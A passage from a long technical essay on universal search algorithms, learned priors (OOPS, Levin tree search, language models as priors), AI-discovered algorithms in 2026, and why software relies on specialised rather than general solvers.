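$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $n$ measures the size of each structured block and $k$ the number of blocks. For fixed $k$ this grows far more slowly than researchers had believed possible. But the standards keep $n$ at 256 and become stronger by increasing $k$, on which the cost depends much more steeply. With $n = 256$, the expression $n^{\log_2 n}$ alone is just $2^{64}$. CIRG estimates that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards, so nearly all the cost comes from $k$ and the hidden constants. Existing attacks are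 much cheaper and already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes, nor a better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. In an update that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, Aaronson wrote that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve the dependence on $k$.

There are also reports of unpublished results. On 25 November Aaronson said he was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories held major cryptographic findings, but much less sure what they were. Two days later he said he knew of a theoretical advance that would not endanger any deployed system, and distinguished it from rumours of results that would. The lattice paper fits his description of the theoretical advance. On 30 November he wrote that he had no specific information about the rumours and could not trace their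 source.

On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged an immediate move to newer encryption, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, quotes the agency's statement that laboratories had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The headline goes further than the quotation, which doesn't name a system or mention a break, and no company has publicly announced such a break. The NSA recommends post-quantum encryption, whose main standards include the lattice schemes that Anthropic's paper concerns, so the paper alone hardly explains the urgency. The discoveries may concern older systems such as RSA. The agency also cited existing worries about quantum computers, and it isn't publicly known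 how much these and the discoveries each contributed.

Even if the worst rumour is true and someone can factor 2,048-bit numbers quickly, that alone would be weak evidence for a universal solver. It would be stronger evidence if unrelated cryptographic schemes, including ciphers that use no number theory, all failed at the same time. Neither the published results nor the NSA's quoted words describe anything like that.

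### Worst cases, exact answers and useful solvers

Some people doubt that NP-completeness matters in practice, because it concerns the hardest instances and exact answers, and real users rarely need either. Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this case at length against writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that the steep growth of hard problems would keep AI systems weak. It lists ways around a hardness theorem: use randomness, settle for good typical performance, specialize, accept an approximate answer, or change the problem. Its best example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. Researchers have solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a route for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. Programs also solve SAT instances from industry, although SAT is NP-complete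 too.

These points are correct, so neither a proof that P equals NP nor a proof that it doesn't would settle the practical claim. But the two main workarounds also have limits.

An algorithm's typical performance depends on where the instances come from. Cryptographic instances are typical in the sense that a simple random process generates them, but if the schemes are secure, fast algorithms fail on nearly all of them. A solver that handles most industrial instances can still fail on every cryptographic one.

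Approximation has limits too, and some are sharp. In 3-SAT with three different variables per condition, each condition fails for just one of the eight combinations of its variables' values, so random guessing meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even for lists on which some assignment meets every condition. Another problem is to divide a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A 1995 method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that a better guarantee is NP-hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the same holds for a range of optimization problems, and quotes the complexity theorist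 Dana Moshkovitz as noting that OpenAI also gave direct proofs for the main cases. The world tour doesn't contradict this, because for cities on a map, unlike for arbitrary tables of distances, polynomial-time methods can come as close to the optimum as one likes.

These approximation theorems are also about worst cases, so the essay's defenders could reasonably raise the same objection to them. No theorem rules out a solver that gives good approximate answers to nearly all the problems people bring to it.

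Still, the essay's list is less helpful to a universal algorithm than to an AI system or a company that can choose its methods. Its example of specialization is sorting. Any method that only compares items needs about $n \log n$ comparisons, while a method made for whole numbers of limited size can sort them in time proportional to $n$. The second method is faster because it gives up generality. Changing the problem helps in the same way, as when a warehouse paints lines on the floor so that its robots don't need to be good at finding their way. To get these gains, a universal algorithm would have to detect, for each new problem, which structure the instances share and which shortcut it permits. Whether one procedure can learn to do that efficiently is a different question from P versus NP, and a proof that P ≠ NP would leave it open.

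## Making universal search faster by learning

Universal search gives a program of $l$ bits a share $2^{-l}$ of the time, but the proof works equally well with other shares. Any prior over programs will do, meaning any assignment of probabilities $P(p)$ that add up to no more than 1. If program $p$ solves the instance and needs $t$ steps for running and checking, the search takes fewer than

$$4 \cdot \frac{t}{P(p)}$$

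steps. Doubling $P(p)$ halves this bound, just as removing one bit from the program would. With Levin's prior, the factor $2^{80}$ for an 80-bit specialist turns a one-millisecond job into $4 \times 10^{13}$ years. With a prior that gives the same specialist a probability of $2^{-20}$, the job takes about 17 minutes.

A prior can't assign high probability to every program, so either the designer has to know in advance which programs will be useful, or the system has to learn this from earlier problems.

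### Training sequences

Ray Solomonoff proposed the second option in the 1980s. According to Achille and Soatto's *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), he observed that experience with old problems lets a solver write useful programs more briefly, because it can reuse parts of earlier solutions. A teacher can therefore set a training sequence of increasingly hard problems, and the solver can give a short name to each piece of code that works.

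Suppose a problem needs a 60-bit program made of three 20-bit pieces. Finding it directly takes about $2^{60}$, or $10^{18}$, trials. If the solver first works on three easier problems that each require one of the pieces, it finds each piece in about a million trials. It then gives each piece a 5-bit name, so the final program is 15 bits long and takes about 33,000 more trials to find, for a total of about 3.2 million. The three names take up 3/32 of the available probability, so programs that don't use them take about 10% longer to find.

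Solomonoff called the ratio $t/P(p)$ the conceptual jump size. A good training sequence replaces one jump that is too large to make with several small ones, but the teacher has to know which easier problems have solutions containing the pieces needed for the hard one.

### The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver

Schmidhuber's first system of this kind raised the probability of each successful program by a fixed amount. A change that suited the first problem could slow the search on the second. His *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (OOPS), from 2002, stores each successful program unchanged. On the next problem, it spends half its time on the latest successful program and extensions of it. It spends the other half on new programs, which must solve all the problems so far but may call, copy or edit the stored programs.

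OOPS tests the extensions only on the new problem. It runs each program while building it, and adds an instruction only when the run reaches the end of the existing code. On the old problems, the stored program stops before reaching that point, so an extension can't break the old solutions.

If a program $p$ solves the current problem in $t$ steps, OOPS needs at most about $8t/P(p)$ steps, where the probability $P(p)$ takes the stored programs into account. One factor of 2 comes from dividing the time in half, another from repeatedly doubling the time limit, and the third from undoing each trial's changes to memory. A program can also change the probabilities of the instructions that follow it, so OOPS can discover better ways to search.

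Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, $n$ disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 disks. Planning software of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail above 15 disks. But a short program can solve the puzzle for any number of disks. It calls itself to move the $n-1$ smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then calls itself again to move the smaller disks on top of it.

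OOPS alone could not get beyond three disks within a week. Schmidhuber therefore trained it first on an easier task, writing $n$ ones followed by $n$ twos. OOPS solved the first five cases with increasingly clumsy extensions of one program. On the sixth it found a short new program that calls itself, and this program also solved the remaining cases up to $n = 30$. The whole task took about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC.

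OOPS then solved the one-disk puzzle in under a millisecond and the two-disk puzzle after more than a day. About three days into the experiment, it found a ten-instruction program for three disks that also works for any number of disks. The first three instructions make the instructions of the ones-and-twos program more probable, and the other seven build the Hanoi procedure. By the end of the fourth day, OOPS had solved all 30 cases, after testing about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

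Schmidhuber credits the earlier task with making the search about 1,000 times faster. He calculated this figure from the probabilities below, because running the search without the earlier task would have taken years.

| Starting point | Probability of a Hanoi solver | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| 73 equally probable instructions | $9.0 \times 10^{-14}$ | 0 |
| Some instructions made more probable by hand | $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$ | −1 |
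| The same, after learning the ones-and-twos task | $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$ | 10 |
| Only the seven necessary instructions, chosen by hand | $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 24 |

The factor of 1,000 comes from comparing the third row with the first. Compared with the second row, the actual starting point, the gain is about 2,000. The last row shows that a designer who already knew the solution could have saved 14 more bits than OOPS saved by learning.

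Schmidhuber also supplied much by hand in the experiment itself. He wrote instructions that move a disk and swap the roles of pegs, gave each peg a symbol, and told the system how many disks there were. He also wrote the instruction that makes an earlier program's instructions more probable, and he chose a training task whose solution has to call itself, as the Hanoi solution does. The experiment shows that a solver can learn from one problem how to search on another, but a person chose which two problems to pair.

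OOPS doesn't invent easier problems for itself, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that a badly chosen sequence of problems can take longer to solve than the final problem alone. Useful code also becomes harder to find as the number of stored programs grows. He estimates that even a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the limit set by physics, could add a program of at most about 200 bits in one minute. This is about 32 instructions from a set of 73 equally probable ones.

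### Searching with a learned policy

Levin tree search, which Laurent Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2018, applies the same principle to problems that require a series of moves. A policy, usually a neural network, gives a probability to each available move. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the path's probability $\pi$. The search always continues from the position with the lowest value of

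$$\frac{d+1}{\pi},$$

where $d$ is the number of moves made so far.

If $c$ is this value at the solution, the search visits at most $c$ positions. Every position it visits before the solution has a value of at most $c$, so a branch that ends with probability $\pi$ contains at most $c\pi$ positions. By Kraft's inequality, applied here to moves instead of bits, the probabilities of all the branch ends add up to at most 1, so the branches together contain at most $c$ positions.

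If a solution is ten moves long and each move has two options, a policy that gives both options equal probability guarantees a solution within $11 \times 1{,}024 = 11{,}264$ visits. If the policy gives each correct move a probability of 0.9, that limit drops to 31 visits.

On long solutions, the probabilities still multiply to a tiny number. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, reduce this problem by starting a new search from every position and dividing the time among these searches according to weights. In their example, the solution lies 100 moves deep in a tree with two options per move, and 1,000 positions halfway down carry a clue, one of which is on the right path. Searching without the clues takes up to $2^{100}$ visits, about $10^{30}$. Finding all the clues and then searching below each one takes about $1001 \times 2^{51}$ visits,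 or $2 \times 10^{18}$. In the best case, $q$ well-placed restarts reduce a time $T$ to about $q\sqrt[q]{T}$, so three restarts would reduce $10^{12}$ steps to roughly 30,000. Misleading clues slow the search, and the paper includes a proof that no method can avoid a slowdown proportional to their number.

The weights can be learned too. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals. One gives more weight to positions in a newly reached region, such as a room the player has just unlocked, and the other to positions that a network judges to be close to the goal. The signals can help each other. In a 30-move example, restarting only once, after either 10 or 20 moves, guarantees a solution within about 4.2 million visits, while restarting at both points guarantees one within about 8,200.

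The system also makes its own training sequence. It starts with a random network, tries thousands of puzzles with a small search budget, and trains the network on the puzzles it solves. When it stops making progress, it raises the budget. The table shows how many positions it expanded during training and how many training puzzles it solved.

| Puzzle | Plain Levin tree search | With learned restarts |
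|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash (collect diamonds and keys) | 1,463 million; 106 of 10,000 solved | 28 million; 9,996 solved |
| CraftWorld (make tools from materials) | 804 million; 315 of 10,000 solved | 156 million; 9,925 solved |
| Travelling salesman on a grid | 1,654 million; all 10,000 solved | 13.5 million; all 10,000 solved |
| Sokoban (push boxes onto targets) | 173 million; 47,378 of 49,000 solved | 95 million; 47,757 solved |

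The gain on the travelling-salesman puzzle is more than a hundredfold, but on Sokoban it is less than twofold. On new Sokoban puzzles, an older method that uses only a learned estimate of the distance to the goal needed fewer expansions, averaging 1,201 compared with 1,736. Tuero and colleagues suspect that Sokoban has fewer of the narrow passages between regions that make new regions a useful signal. Although the learning method is general, they trained a separate network for each type of puzzle, so each trained solver is specialised to one type.

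A language model can provide a policy for many kinds of problem because it gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) treats each step of a model's written reasoning as a move and uses the model's probabilities to guide Levin tree search. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, this method solved 70.4% of a set of logic problems, while a search that follows one line of reasoning to its end before trying another solved 49.0%. Both methods solved 47% of problems that involved sorting short lists.

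These searches stop at the first finished answer, right or wrong, because the system cannot check answers while it works. The guarantee therefore limits the time to find some answer, not necessarily a correct one. It also covers only the steps the model proposes, at most three at each point, so the search may never find a solution.

### Language models as priors over programs

Achille and Soatto extend Levin's theory to such systems. In place of a program they consider a chain of reasoning $h$, to which a language model gives a probability $\nu(h)$. If the chain has $T(h)$ steps, they define the time needed to find it as

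$$\frac{T(h)}{\nu(h)}.$$

This definition prevents lucky guesses from making a method look fast. Suppose the only way to find an $n$-bit password is to try all $2^n$ possibilities. A program could guess the first $k$ bits at random and search through the rest in $2^{n-k}$ steps, but it would succeed with probability only $2^{-k}$. The ratio of steps to probability is therefore $2^n$ for every $k$.

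Training on data $D$ changes the probability of the chain to $\nu(h \mid D)$, and the speed-up is

$$\frac{T(h)/\nu(h)}{T(h)/\nu(h \mid D)} = \frac{\nu(h \mid D)}{\nu(h)} = 2^{I(h:D)}.$$

Here $I(h:D)$ is the information that the training data and the solution share, measured as the number of bits by which the data shorten the solution's description. The logarithm of the speed-up equals this information, so 30 shared bits make the search about a billion times faster. Achille and Soatto note that the result follows from the definitions by simple algebra. To find the best speed-up any learner could achieve, they replace the model's probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how much a particular model will gain from particular data.

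The same formula applies to hints in a prompt. Ten bits of relevant information, which may be only a few words, make the search about 1,000 times faster and could reduce 17 hours to one minute. A prompt that contains the complete plan eliminates the search. If an expert suggests the right technique to an AI system, some of the system's speed is due to the expert.

### How much the data can teach

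A second theorem limits the speed-up by the complexity of whatever produces the data. If a source $q$ generates both the training solutions and the new ones independently, then

$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) \le K(q).$$

One version in the paper has an equals sign, but the argument supports only an upper limit. An untrained universal search can guess a description of the source, which takes only about a million guesses if the description is 20 bits long. Training can save at most those guesses. A complicated source leaves more to learn, which fits Legg's theorem that a powerful predictor can't be short.

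Achille and Soatto argue that human writing is such a source, because it keeps referring to facts, some of them often and most of them rarely. They assume that the information shared by two stretches of text grows as a power of their length, with an exponent $\beta$ of about 0.8 for natural language. A solution of $T$ tokens after training on $n$ tokens then gains

$$T^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T}{n^{1-\beta}}$$

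bits, apart from constant factors. For a 10,000-token solution, the maximum is about 1,585 bits. Training on 100,000 tokens gives half of that and training on 10 billion gives 95%. The authors consider 100,000 tokens a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, since a real model has to see a fact several times before it learns it, and the training text may hardly mention the facts that a hard question needs.

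Even after an enormous speed-up, the search can still be extremely long. If the trained model still has 0.01 bits of uncertainty per token, a particular 10,000-token solution has a probability of $2^{-100}$. The search may be much shorter than this suggests, because many different chains of reasoning lead to a correct answer and their probabilities add up. But the formula gives only the speed-up, and a judge needs to know how long the remaining search will take.

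A more serious problem with using Kolmogorov complexity here is that it ignores computing time. The rules of Sokoban are short, and a short program can solve any solvable level by trying all moves. By this measure, solutions that a computer works out for itself contain almost no information beyond the rules and the levels. Yet Tuero and colleagues' networks became much faster by training on such solutions. The equation for the speed-up still holds with the model's own probabilities, but the Kolmogorov version leaves out the benefit of remembering the results of long computations.

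### Success by brute force

Learning is necessary only if time is short. If an untrained search would take $L$ steps and the time limit is $T$, the system needs to learn about

$$\log_2 \frac{L}{T}$$

bits. A problem that takes $2^{60}$ steps without training requires 30 bits when the limit is $2^{30}$ steps, 10 bits when it is $2^{50}$, and none when it is $2^{60}$.

Achille and Soatto call the last case the "savant" regime. A system with ample computing power can get every answer right by brute force without learning anything that would help with another problem. For example, it could play perfect chess by examining every possible game. Rewarding only correct answers would not push such a system to learn, so Achille and Soatto recommend also penalizing the time it takes, as the training of many reasoning models already does.

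The curve of learning against computing power is a simplified illustration, not a measurement. Complete brute force is out of reach for most hard problems, as the table for Levin's search showed. But a system can rely partly on brute force, so its score may rise with more computing power even if it has learned nothing new. Measuring success rates at a fixed amount of computing power helps distinguish learning from the effect of extra computing power.

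### When the checker makes mistakes

All these theorems assume a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, a setting the paper calls "admittedly narrow". Even a small error rate can ruin a long search. Suppose the search goes through $10^{12}$ wrong answers before it reaches a correct one, and the checker accepts one in a billion of them. About 1,000 wrong answers would pass, so the search would almost certainly stop at a wrong answer.

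A better prior helps here as well. If training saves 30 bits, the search tries only about 1,000 wrong answers, and the chance that the checker accepts one falls to about one in a million. But this calculation assumes that the checker's errors are unrelated to the prior. A model trained on text that people found convincing may produce the kind of wrong answer that a flawed checker accepts, and more training could then make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer.

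Many problems have a score, such as the profit from a business plan, but no pass mark. Achille and Soatto adapt a rule by the economist Martin Weitzman for deciding when to stop searching, but the rule requires a forecast of how much the score would improve with further work. The solver has to learn to make that forecast and can't check it in advance.

### General systems that find specialists

General AI systems have recently found new specialist algorithms in mathematics, where answers can be checked unusually well. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one that finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. It makes no random choices and runs in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. According to Aaronson, finding such an algorithm had been a major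 open problem for decades, and his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it. The three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, and the researchers verified and then simplified its work.

The practical gain is small. A randomized linear-time algorithm had existed since the 1990s, and the best non-random algorithm was slower than linear only by a factor of the inverse Ackermann function, which is at most 4 for any network that could physically exist.

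In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a close relative of universal search, a spanning-tree algorithm that they proved optimal up to a constant factor, although nobody knew its running time. It finds the best procedures for very small networks by exhaustive search and uses them on larger ones. The AI system contributed an algorithm whose speed people can prove. If that algorithm uses the costs of links only by comparing them, then the 2002 algorithm must always have run in linear time too.

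OpenAI's work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is a second case. The standard fast method takes about $n \log n$ operations for $n$ samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. In November the company proved that about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations are enough, and that no method that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants can use fewer. For a million samples, $\log_2 n$ is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the November method would be about 4.5 times faster than the standard one if the constant factors left out of these estimates were equal.

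In discussing priors, Achille and Soatto use the standard fast Fourier transform as an example of a routine that deserves a short name. The new result shows a danger of such names, because a prior that gave the standard routine nearly all the probability would have made a better one almost impossible to find.

In both cases the search happens once, and afterwards anyone can run the specialized algorithm without the AI system. The time spent searching is therefore like the start-up time in Hutter's algorithm, but Hutter's start-up time is far too long for any computer, while the AI systems finished their searches. However, Hutter's method is guaranteed to find the program if a proof exists, and a language model is not. The two published successes also don't show how many problems the same systems failed to solve.

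### The algorithm or the knowledge

The search procedures in these systems are short and general, but they become fast only with a good prior, such as knowledge learned from earlier problems. OOPS used the same search before and after the ones-and-twos task, and the 10 or 11 bits it gained came from a stored program. Levin tree search ran the same code on all four puzzles but needed a different trained network for each.

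A system can learn the knowledge itself. Tuero and colleagues' system started with random networks and no example solutions, and it learned from its own successes. Its designers supplied the rules, thousands of puzzles of varying difficulty and a perfect checker. With these, a general learning algorithm can use computing time to gain knowledge. 6.2 Astra probably also drew on decades of published research about spanning trees, but nobody has measured how many bits this contributed.

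Knowledge from one source doesn't speed up the search for every problem's solution. If the training data share no information with a new problem, the formula gives a speed-up of $2^0 = 1$, and the system is as slow as an untrained search. Cryptographers create this situation when they choose a cipher's secret key at random, because training data can't make one key more probable than another. A trained system would have to find a weakness in the cipher itself to break it faster than by trying every key.

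## What the lack of general algorithms in software shows

If a short search procedure with the right knowledge can solve problems quickly, one might expect to find such a procedure inside ordinary programs. Yet a laptop contains thousands of separate routines for sorting lists, drawing letters, compressing photographs and so on. This suggests an argument against a universal algorithm that is fast enough to use:

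1. A cheap algorithm that nearly matched every specialist would be worth a fortune, because companies could stop paying people to write the specialists.
2. Programmers would therefore build it into databases, compilers (which translate programs into machine instructions), codecs (which compress sound and video) and schedulers (which decide where and when jobs run).
3. These programs consist of specialised routines instead.
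4. So a cheap universal algorithm probably doesn't exist.

The argument bears only on the practical claim, because an algorithm can exist for decades without appearing in software, as universal search has.

### Who has argued something similar

The closest versions come from a dispute about how suddenly AI might improve. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists of blog posts and a live debate in which Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagree about how much a few good ideas can achieve.

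Robin Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He thinks the power of minds is similarly "largely about content", so he doesn't expect a theory that would suddenly make a new mind vastly better, just as nobody expects a theory of cities that would suddenly make a new city vastly better than New York.

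Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more weight to insights, by which he means knowledge that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. But in 2011 even he guessed that building a mind would take about ten more major insights: "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He also thought that one or two advances in a machine's basic design might let it outcompete everyone else.

Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, argues more directly from software. He knows of no single advance in AI that was astronomically better than what came before. He guesses that thousands of developers work on Microsoft Office, which is far simpler than a mammal's brain, and he takes seriously the view that much of human intelligence is finely tuned, built-in software. He also grants that a general tool sometimes makes specialised ones obsolete all at once.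 In 2015 a single DeepMind program learned dozens of Atari games from screen pixels. Tomasik replies that few people had tried hard to write programs for those games. DeepMind's program also played Ms. Pac-Man worse than people and scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge.

In a second essay, Tomasik, in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, gives a calculation. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important parts. If one part grows by 10,000% in a year and the others by 2%, the whole economy only doubles:

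$$0.01 \times 101 + 0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 2.$$

He expects AI systems to improve in the same gradual way, because they too depend on many parts. This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough in one kind of task would transform software, but it doesn't apply to a universal algorithm, which would improve all 100 parts together.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited job, such as translating languages or steering cars. One of these services develops new ones, and Drexler holds that the collection could eventually cover almost any task. This account is compatible with a general algorithm, because a procedure that can build a good specialist for any task is itself a general problem solver, as long as we count the building time as part of the time it takes to solve the problem.

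The three writers who favour gradual progress or separate services discuss how AI will develop, and none concludes that a universal algorithm is impossible.

### The General Problem Solver

The argument from absence owes much of its appeal to an early program that aimed at generality and never became useful. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in 1957. Its main method was means–ends analysis:

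1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up in a table an action that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the action is possible, take it. If not, adopt the new goal of making it possible, and apply the same method to that goal.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

In the Towers of Hanoi with two disks, both disks start on the left peg and must end on the right peg. The most important difference from the goal is that the large disk is on the wrong peg, so GPS tries to move it to the right. The small disk is in the way, so GPS first moves it to the middle peg. It then moves the large disk to the right peg, followed by the small disk. There are 16 sequences of three legal moves from the starting position, and GPS finds the only one that works without trying the others.

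The method contains nothing about disks or pegs, so a person has to supply the possible situations, the actions, the kinds of difference, their order of importance, and the table that links differences to actions. In this puzzle, knowing that the largest disk matters most is much of the solution.

GPS began with proofs in symbolic logic. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*, Ernst and Newell (1967) considered how such a program should represent its tasks. In a book two years later, they described GPS's work on eleven kinds of task, including the Towers of Hanoi, ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, continuing a series of letters, and finding integrals.

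All eleven tasks were small. GPS solved only a few simple integrals, while James Slagle's specialised program SAINT had solved 84 of 86 integration problems by 1961, most of them from university examinations. The representation caused trouble because it had to be general enough to express every task and simple enough for GPS to find the differences. When removing one difference kept bringing back another, the table gave little guidance and the search grew quickly. GPS also could not learn from one task to help with the next, an ability that later made OOPS faster.

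According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell increasingly concentrated on overcoming the inflexibility of GPS and his other early programs, which led to a more general system called Soar. Other researchers gave up on generality for a while. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), Newell dates the field's dispute over "power versus generality" to 1965–1975 and its dispute over "search versus knowledge" to 1965–1980. He calls the move from search to knowledge an apparent paradigm shift, but cautions that he took sides in some of this history.

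### The knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University led the move towards programs built on expert knowledge. From 1965 he and his colleagues built DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements using rules that chemists supplied. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, recommended antibiotics using about 500 rules from physicians. In a 1979 test, specialists judged 65% of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes mainly from the subject knowledge it contains, and very little from its method of reasoning.

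In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Douglas Lenat states this as the Knowledge Principle: to perform a complex task well, a program must know a great deal about the world in which it operates. His Breadth Hypothesis adds that in unexpected situations, a program must be able to fall back on more general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat had already begun to act on these ideas in 1984, when he started Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand in a form a computer could use.

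Hanson found Lenat's reasoning behind Cyc plausible and expected that, if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's. Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost entirely "fake knowledge", because its symbols had no connection to anything outside the program. Lenat was right that a capable program needs broad knowledge, but wrong about how to supply it. The builders of language models did not rely on Cyc. They trained general learning programs on enormous amounts of ordinary text, and the models acquired far broader knowledge than Lenat's staff ever typed in.

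This history is weaker evidence against general algorithms than it seems. MYCIN's method of reasoning was not specific to medicine. Its developers removed the medical rules and called the remaining program EMYCIN, and other researchers added rules about lung disease to make another specialised program. Only the knowledge was specialised, so a count of specialised programs would leave out the algorithm they shared.

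### General algorithms that software does use

Software consists partly of specialised routines, but it also uses general methods. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has to choose the order in which to combine tables when it answers a query. By default, it searches the orders systematically for up to 11 tables. From 12 tables on, it switches to a genetic algorithm, a general method that repeatedly mixes and varies the best candidates so far. Several other general methods are used far more widely.

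**SAT solvers.** Because SAT is NP-complete, one solver can help to check a chip design, resolve conflicts between software packages and prove a theorem in mathematics. Most modern solvers follow a design that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah published in 1996. They guess values for some variables, work out the consequences, and learn a new condition from each failure. Suppose the list includes these two conditions:

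$$(\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or } c), \qquad (\text{not } a \text{ or not } b \text{ or not } c).$$

If the solver makes $a$ and $b$ true, then $c$ has to be both true and false. The solver therefore adds the condition (not $a$ or not $b$) and never tries that combination again. In a problem with 102 variables, this condition rules out $2^{100}$ assignments.

SAT solvers handle many industrial problems with millions of variables. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used them to prove that nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue without giving the same colour to some $a$, $b$ and $c$ where $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The proof took 800 processor cores about two days and filled 200 terabytes. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in 2022 that the company's cloud service sent a billion queries a day to solvers that extend SAT to arithmetic and text.

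They can still fail on problems that are trivial for a person, such as showing that 51 pigeons don't fit into 50 holes with one pigeon in each. A program that counts pigeons and holes answers immediately, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning behind these learned conditions needs exponentially many steps as the number of pigeons grows.

**Integer programming** solvers find the best whole-number values for unknowns that must satisfy linear conditions, such as how many crews an airline should send on each route. Thorsten Koch and colleagues found in 2022 that over about two decades, better algorithms had made the solvers roughly 50 times faster on average and better hardware another 20 times, a total of about 1,000. Companies sell the best solvers under commercial licences, so a useful general method does make money, as the argument assumes. But specialists can do better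 on particular problems. The program that solved a travelling-salesman instance with 85,900 cities combined a general solver for linear conditions with many techniques made only for the travelling-salesman problem.

Domain-independent planners are the closest successors of the General Problem Solver (GPS). The user describes each action's requirements and effects, and the planner estimates how far any situation is from the goal. One way to do this is to assume that actions never undo anything, solve that much easier problem, and count the actions in the solution. This removes the need for GPS's handmade table, but the estimate can be badly wrong in puzzles where a single bad move makes the puzzle unsolvable.

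**Gradient descent.** This method trains neural networks. It adjusts a network's numbers $w$ step by step in the direction that reduces its error $L$ fastest,

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Programmers use it for speech, images, text and board games, usually with changes to the network and the data but not to the basic rule. It has striking failures too. Suppose the task is to say whether a secret subset of 50 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the direction of the step is almost the same whichever subset is correct, so it gives practically no guidance. A standard method for solving simultaneous equations finds the subset from little more than 50 examples.

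**One method for all constraint problems.** In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra found a general way to satisfy as many conditions as possible when each condition involves only a few variables. A simpler version, published with David Steurer in 2009, works as follows:

1. Replace each variable with an arrow in a space of many dimensions, which turns the task into one that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
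2. Project the arrows at random onto a space of few dimensions.
3. Group the arrows that end up close together, give all the variables in a group the same value, and try every combination of values for the groups.

On every problem of this kind, the method guarantees a result at least as good as that of any other known polynomial-time method, to within any margin the user chooses. Raghavendra proved that a better guarantee is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, and OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. No polynomial-time method can therefore give a better guarantee for this very wide class of problems unless P = NP. The general algorithm is nevertheless absent from software, where programmers use specialised methods because trying every combination is far too slow. If the small space has five dimensions, each divided into ten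 intervals, there can be 100,000 groups and $2^{100{,}000}$ combinations.

### Portfolios

A program can choose which of several solvers to run on a given problem. John Rice described this selection problem in 1976, and programmers use the term "portfolio" for a set of solvers combined with a program that chooses among them. SATzilla, by Lin Xu and colleagues, won several medals in the 2007 SAT competition. It measured features of each instance, such as the ratio of conditions to variables, then predicted how long each solver would take and ran the one with the shortest predicted time. Delfi, a planner that won a main prize in the 2018 planning competition, turned each problem into an image, and a neural network used the image to choose a planner.

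The table shows how this can help, with made-up times in seconds.

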